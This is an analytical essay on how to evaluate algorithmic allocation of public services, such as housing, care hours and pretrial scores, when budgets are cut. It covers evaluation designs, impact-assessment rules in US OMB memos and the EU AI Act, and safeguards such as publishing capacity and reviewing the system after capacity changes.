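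The measured effect on the group gap also depends on the baseline. If the agency had previously given each category of need a fixed share of places, as in the earlier example, strict ranking would raise the relative gap by 0.05 with 500 places but by 0.93 with 200. With 200 places, it would also reach twice as many people in high need as fixed shares would, so an evaluator should compare the two rules on both the gap and the number of people in high need reached.

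Comparing one algorithm with one set of categories may still mislead, because developers could have chosen another model. *A Baseline that Matters* compares categorical prioritization with a Rashomon set, a range of models that predict almost equally well. If every model in the set treats a group worse than the old categories did, the cause is probably the data or the choice of outcome. If only some do, the agency can pick one that doesn't and lose little accuracy.

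### A tool that arrives with a reform

Real agencies rarely provide all four results. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should evaluate a prediction tool as a policy intervention, by what changes when an agency starts using it. They note that agencies often adopt a tool because of a wider reform, which makes the tool's effect hard to isolate. For example, risk scores for defendants awaiting trial came into use while American prosecutors and legislators were also changing bail, so either change might explain a fall in racial disparities.

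Liu and colleagues add that a tool can lend legitimacy to austerity. The four results cannot be used to test this, because in them the algorithm and the cut are separate choices. If a ministry would never have cut the programme without the promise of better targeting, the algorithm helped cause the cut, and the fair comparison is between the old programme and the cut and algorithm together. If the ministry would have cut anyway, as seems likely for New York's fire companies given the city's finances, the fair comparison is between two ways of running the smaller programme. Evidence on which case applies has to come from budget papers, the timing of decisions and similar agencies that made cuts without an algorithm.

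### Designs that fill in the missing results

If an agency keeps the same algorithm when its budget falls, researchers can measure the cut's effect under that algorithm. Saved scores are enough to identify who lost a place. To estimate how the loss affected them, researchers can compare people just above and just below the cutoff, as they did with Wisconsin's risk labels. This comparison measures the value of the last few places, so it predicts the effect of a small cut better than that of a large one. If more people share the cutoff score than there are places left, and the agency chooses among them at random, the result is a small randomized trial. Liu and colleagues cite a 2002 study that used such ties to evaluate compulsory re-employment services.

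The same software may allocate services less well after a cut, because a model trained on years of generous support predicts how people fare with that support. With less support, the same people may be at much higher risk, and the model may now underestimate the risk for those who relied on the service most. Using the table's R² of 0.25 means assuming that this doesn't happen.

Researchers can separate the algorithm's effect from the cut's by holding the number of places fixed and comparing allocation rules, either on past records or in a trial. Kube (2023) used records of 10,043 cases in the St. Louis homelessness system from 2009 to 2014. A model estimated which service was most likely to keep each household from becoming homeless within two years. The study turned these estimates into simple priority rules for groups of households and tested the rules in a simulation. Such simulations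 cost little and put nobody at risk, but they depend on the model's estimate of how each household would have fared with a service it never received.

A trial avoids that assumption. In Dane County, Wisconsin, chance determined whether a judge saw a defendant's pretrial risk score during a 30-month period from 2017 to 2019. Seeing the score made almost no difference to judges' decisions overall. A trial can also show whether staff use a tool at all. In an earlier trial, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers. If that happened in the running example, the switch from lottery to algorithm would add nobody, whatever the formula predicts. But Liu and colleagues report that judges may pay less attention to a score they see only for some cases, and suggest that randomizing by judge may therefore show a much larger effect than randomizing by case.

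Trials of allocation rules are also complicated by the fact that a place given to one person is unavailable to the next. Liu and colleagues describe a digital health service that did well in a pilot and then failed in a larger trial. The charity running it had limited staff, so each additional patient slowed help for the others. The pilot's result did not carry over to a trial with less staff capacity per patient. An agency that tests its algorithm while fully staffed should expect the same difficulty in applying its results after a cut.

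An agency may also worry that randomizing will deny places to people who need them. In *Balancing Learning and Targeting in Predictive Allocation*, Wilder and Welle discuss how to learn what a service achieves while still directing most of it to people in need. The general idea is similar to the partial lottery.

**Staggered introduction.** Indiana's county-by-county rollout let researchers compare automated counties with the rest. This comparison works when nothing else changes along with the new system. If every office that gets the algorithm also loses places, a staggered rollout measures their combined effect. Kentucky's 2011 bail law also combined two changes. It made judges take a risk score into account, and it told them to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without a cash bond unless they gave a reason. A study found that judges became more lenient and that white defendants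 benefited more than black defendants, but its before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the new default.

A ministry could measure the two effects separately by introducing the algorithm and the cut at different times in different offices. With 40 similar offices, it could randomly assign ten to each of four conditions for a year: no change, the algorithm only, the cut only, and both. In the second year every office would get both. The design would delay savings by a year in the 20 offices that start without the cut, and delay the algorithm's benefits by a year in the 20 that start without the algorithm.

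The interaction is the hardest quantity to estimate. It is a difference between two differences, so its margin of error is twice that of the algorithm's average effect, and estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many offices. With ten offices in each condition, a ministry might learn that the algorithm helps without learning whether it helps less after a cut. Applicants may also travel from offices with fewer places to offices that kept theirs. The Social Security closings crowded neighbouring offices, and a similar spillover here would make the cut look less harmful than it is.

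**Running the old rule in shadow.** After switching to the algorithm, an agency can keep ranking the same applicants by the old rule without acting on the result. By moving the cutoff on each ranking, it can work out who would get a place under either rule, with or without the cut, using one year's applicants. Nobody loses a place for the study, and the extra cost is small if the old rule needs only a few facts that the agency collects anyway. If the agency starts before the switch, running the algorithm in shadow while still allocating places by the old rule, it can see in advance who would gain and lose.

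Shadow rankings show who would have received a place but not how it would have affected them, which is their main weakness. Records also understate need among people who received the service. If someone at risk of eviction gets a place and keeps the home, their original risk looks low in the records. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes they can observe.

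Shadow rankings are also harder to produce when people made the decisions. Arkansas could have kept running an old formula at almost no cost, but it would have had to pay nurses to keep setting hours that no one would use. Staff may also act differently when a result doesn't count. Liu and colleagues cite child welfare research in which caseworkers adjusted what they entered into a tool to get the outcome they thought was right. Staff have no reason to do that for a shadow ranking, so it may reflect the old rule as written rather than as staff applied it.

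### Do impact assessments ask about capacity?

Governments increasingly require agencies to assess an AI system before they use it, and these assessments would be a natural place to record the four results. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies. Its *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued in March 2024 under President Biden, required an impact assessment. The three main parts were the system's purpose and expected benefit, its risks, and the quality of its data, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *OMB releases final guidance memo on the government's use of AI*.

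The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 but kept much of its substance. Friedler (2026) traces the protections in both memos to earlier work on civil rights by researchers, campaigners and government bodies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires agencies to assess any "high-impact" system, a category presumed to include tools that decide on benefits, access to public housing or the allocation of care under public insurance.

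| What the 2025 assessment must cover | What it could reveal about a cut |
|---|---|
| Expected benefit compared with existing processes | The effect of changing the rule, if the agency holds the number of places fixed |
| Direct costs and expected savings | The size of a saving, but not whether it comes from cheaper decisions or fewer places |
| Impacts of using or not using AI on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | Gaps between groups, at whatever budget the agency assumes |
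| Reassessment after significant modifications | New figures after a cut, if the agency counts a cut as a modification |

No item requires an agency to state how many people the programme can serve. The comparison with existing processes comes close to what Johnson and Zhang recommend, but an agency could satisfy it by comparing the old rule at the old budget with the algorithm at the new one. In the running example, the agency would then report a gain of 11 people over a lottery and omit the 36 people the cut takes away.

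The rule on reassessment is more promising. OMB's definition of a significant modification includes a change in the conditions or context of use that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A deep cut in places plausibly qualifies. In the running example, cutting places from 500 to 200 raises the ratio between the groups from 1.38 to 2.33 with no change to the software. But the definition does not mention budgets or places, and the official who decides whether it applies works for the agency that made the cut.

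The memo also excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. A points table for housing or a formula like Arkansas's would probably fall outside it. An agency could therefore avoid the assessment by using a cruder tool, even though a strict order of categories widens gaps in the same way when a service is cut. The memo is also addressed to federal agencies, while states, counties and cities run many of the services that ration places.

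Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required safeguards to high-impact systems or stop using them. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that several had missed the deadline. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency had reclassified some tools as not high-impact, which exempts those tools from the safeguards. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, had not published an updated list of its systems. Adding a question about capacity would help little if agencies did not answer the existing questions.

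European rules have a similar gap. The European Union AI Act's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess, before using a high-risk system, how it could affect fundamental rights. They must describe the process the system will be part of, how long and how often they will use it, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those people, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs. They must update the assessment when any of this changes.

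An agency that took the risks seriously would have to consider people whom the system ranks just below the cutoff, and would then need to update after a cut. But it would not have to give the number of places or compare budgets. The duty does not yet apply. According to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 amendment postponed it for most public-service uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027.

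EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, reports that the rights assessments survived pressure to weaken or remove them. But the final text lets agencies refer to their data protection assessments, which EDRi worries could become a shortcut. Data protection assessments would be poor at detecting the effects of a cut, because halving a programme does not change how the agency handles personal data. Such an assessment could stay accurate while the chance of getting a place fell by half. The European Commission plans to publish a template for the rights assessments, and the template could include a line for capacity without any change in the law.

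### Safeguards an agency could adopt now

The easiest safeguard is to set the number of places in one document, adopt the algorithm in another, and publish both. Moon and Guha warn against conflating efficient prioritization with reduced resources, and a published total makes the difference visible. The agency should also publish the number of applicants, because places per applicant can fall when demand rises as well as when places are cut. Where a benefit has no fixed total, as with home care hours in Arkansas, the agency would instead publish the totals it expects for the same recipients under the old and new rules.

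Publication doesn't prevent a cut, and ministers may already have counted on the algorithm when they chose the total, as British ministers did with efficiency targets in the Spending Review. But the ministry would have to defend the smaller total as a budget decision, and critics could no longer blame the software for it by default.

A second safeguard is a new review whenever capacity changes by more than a set amount, say 10% of places per applicant. The review could be short, because the agency already has the scores and needs only to move the cutoff. It would report how many high-need people the programme still reaches, each group's receipt rate, and whether any equity rule still works at the new size. The change has to be measured from the last review, not from the previous year, because New Zealand's three planned budget cuts would each stay below a yearly threshold of 10% but together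 exceed it. In an emergency, such as a sudden doubling of applications, the agency should act first and review afterwards, since freezing the system until the review was finished would harm the people the rule was meant to protect.

Rules about where savings go are more contentious. Suppose a place in the running example costs $1,000, and the algorithm cuts the cost of assessing each of the 1,000 applicants from $50 to $10. The agency saves $40,000. If it may keep the money, it can pay for 40 more places, and the programme reaches about 99 people in high need instead of 87. If the ministry takes the money, the number stays at 87. Liu and colleagues point out that a prediction tool also has continuing costs for maintenance, evaluation and staff training, so the agency should subtract these from the savings.

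The rule would have to cover only savings from cheaper decisions. If an agency could also keep the money it saved when eligible people dropped out, it would profit from making its forms harder, contrary to the rule's purpose.

The money saved under such a rule might do more good elsewhere. A training programme with short queues has a weaker claim to $40,000 than a shelter that turns people away every night, and a government that lets every agency keep its savings cannot move that money between them. Letting the agency keep part of the saving is a reasonable compromise, because staff have no reason to look for savings if the ministry takes everything. If the ministry wants the rest, it can take it through the ordinary budget and say which service will receive it.
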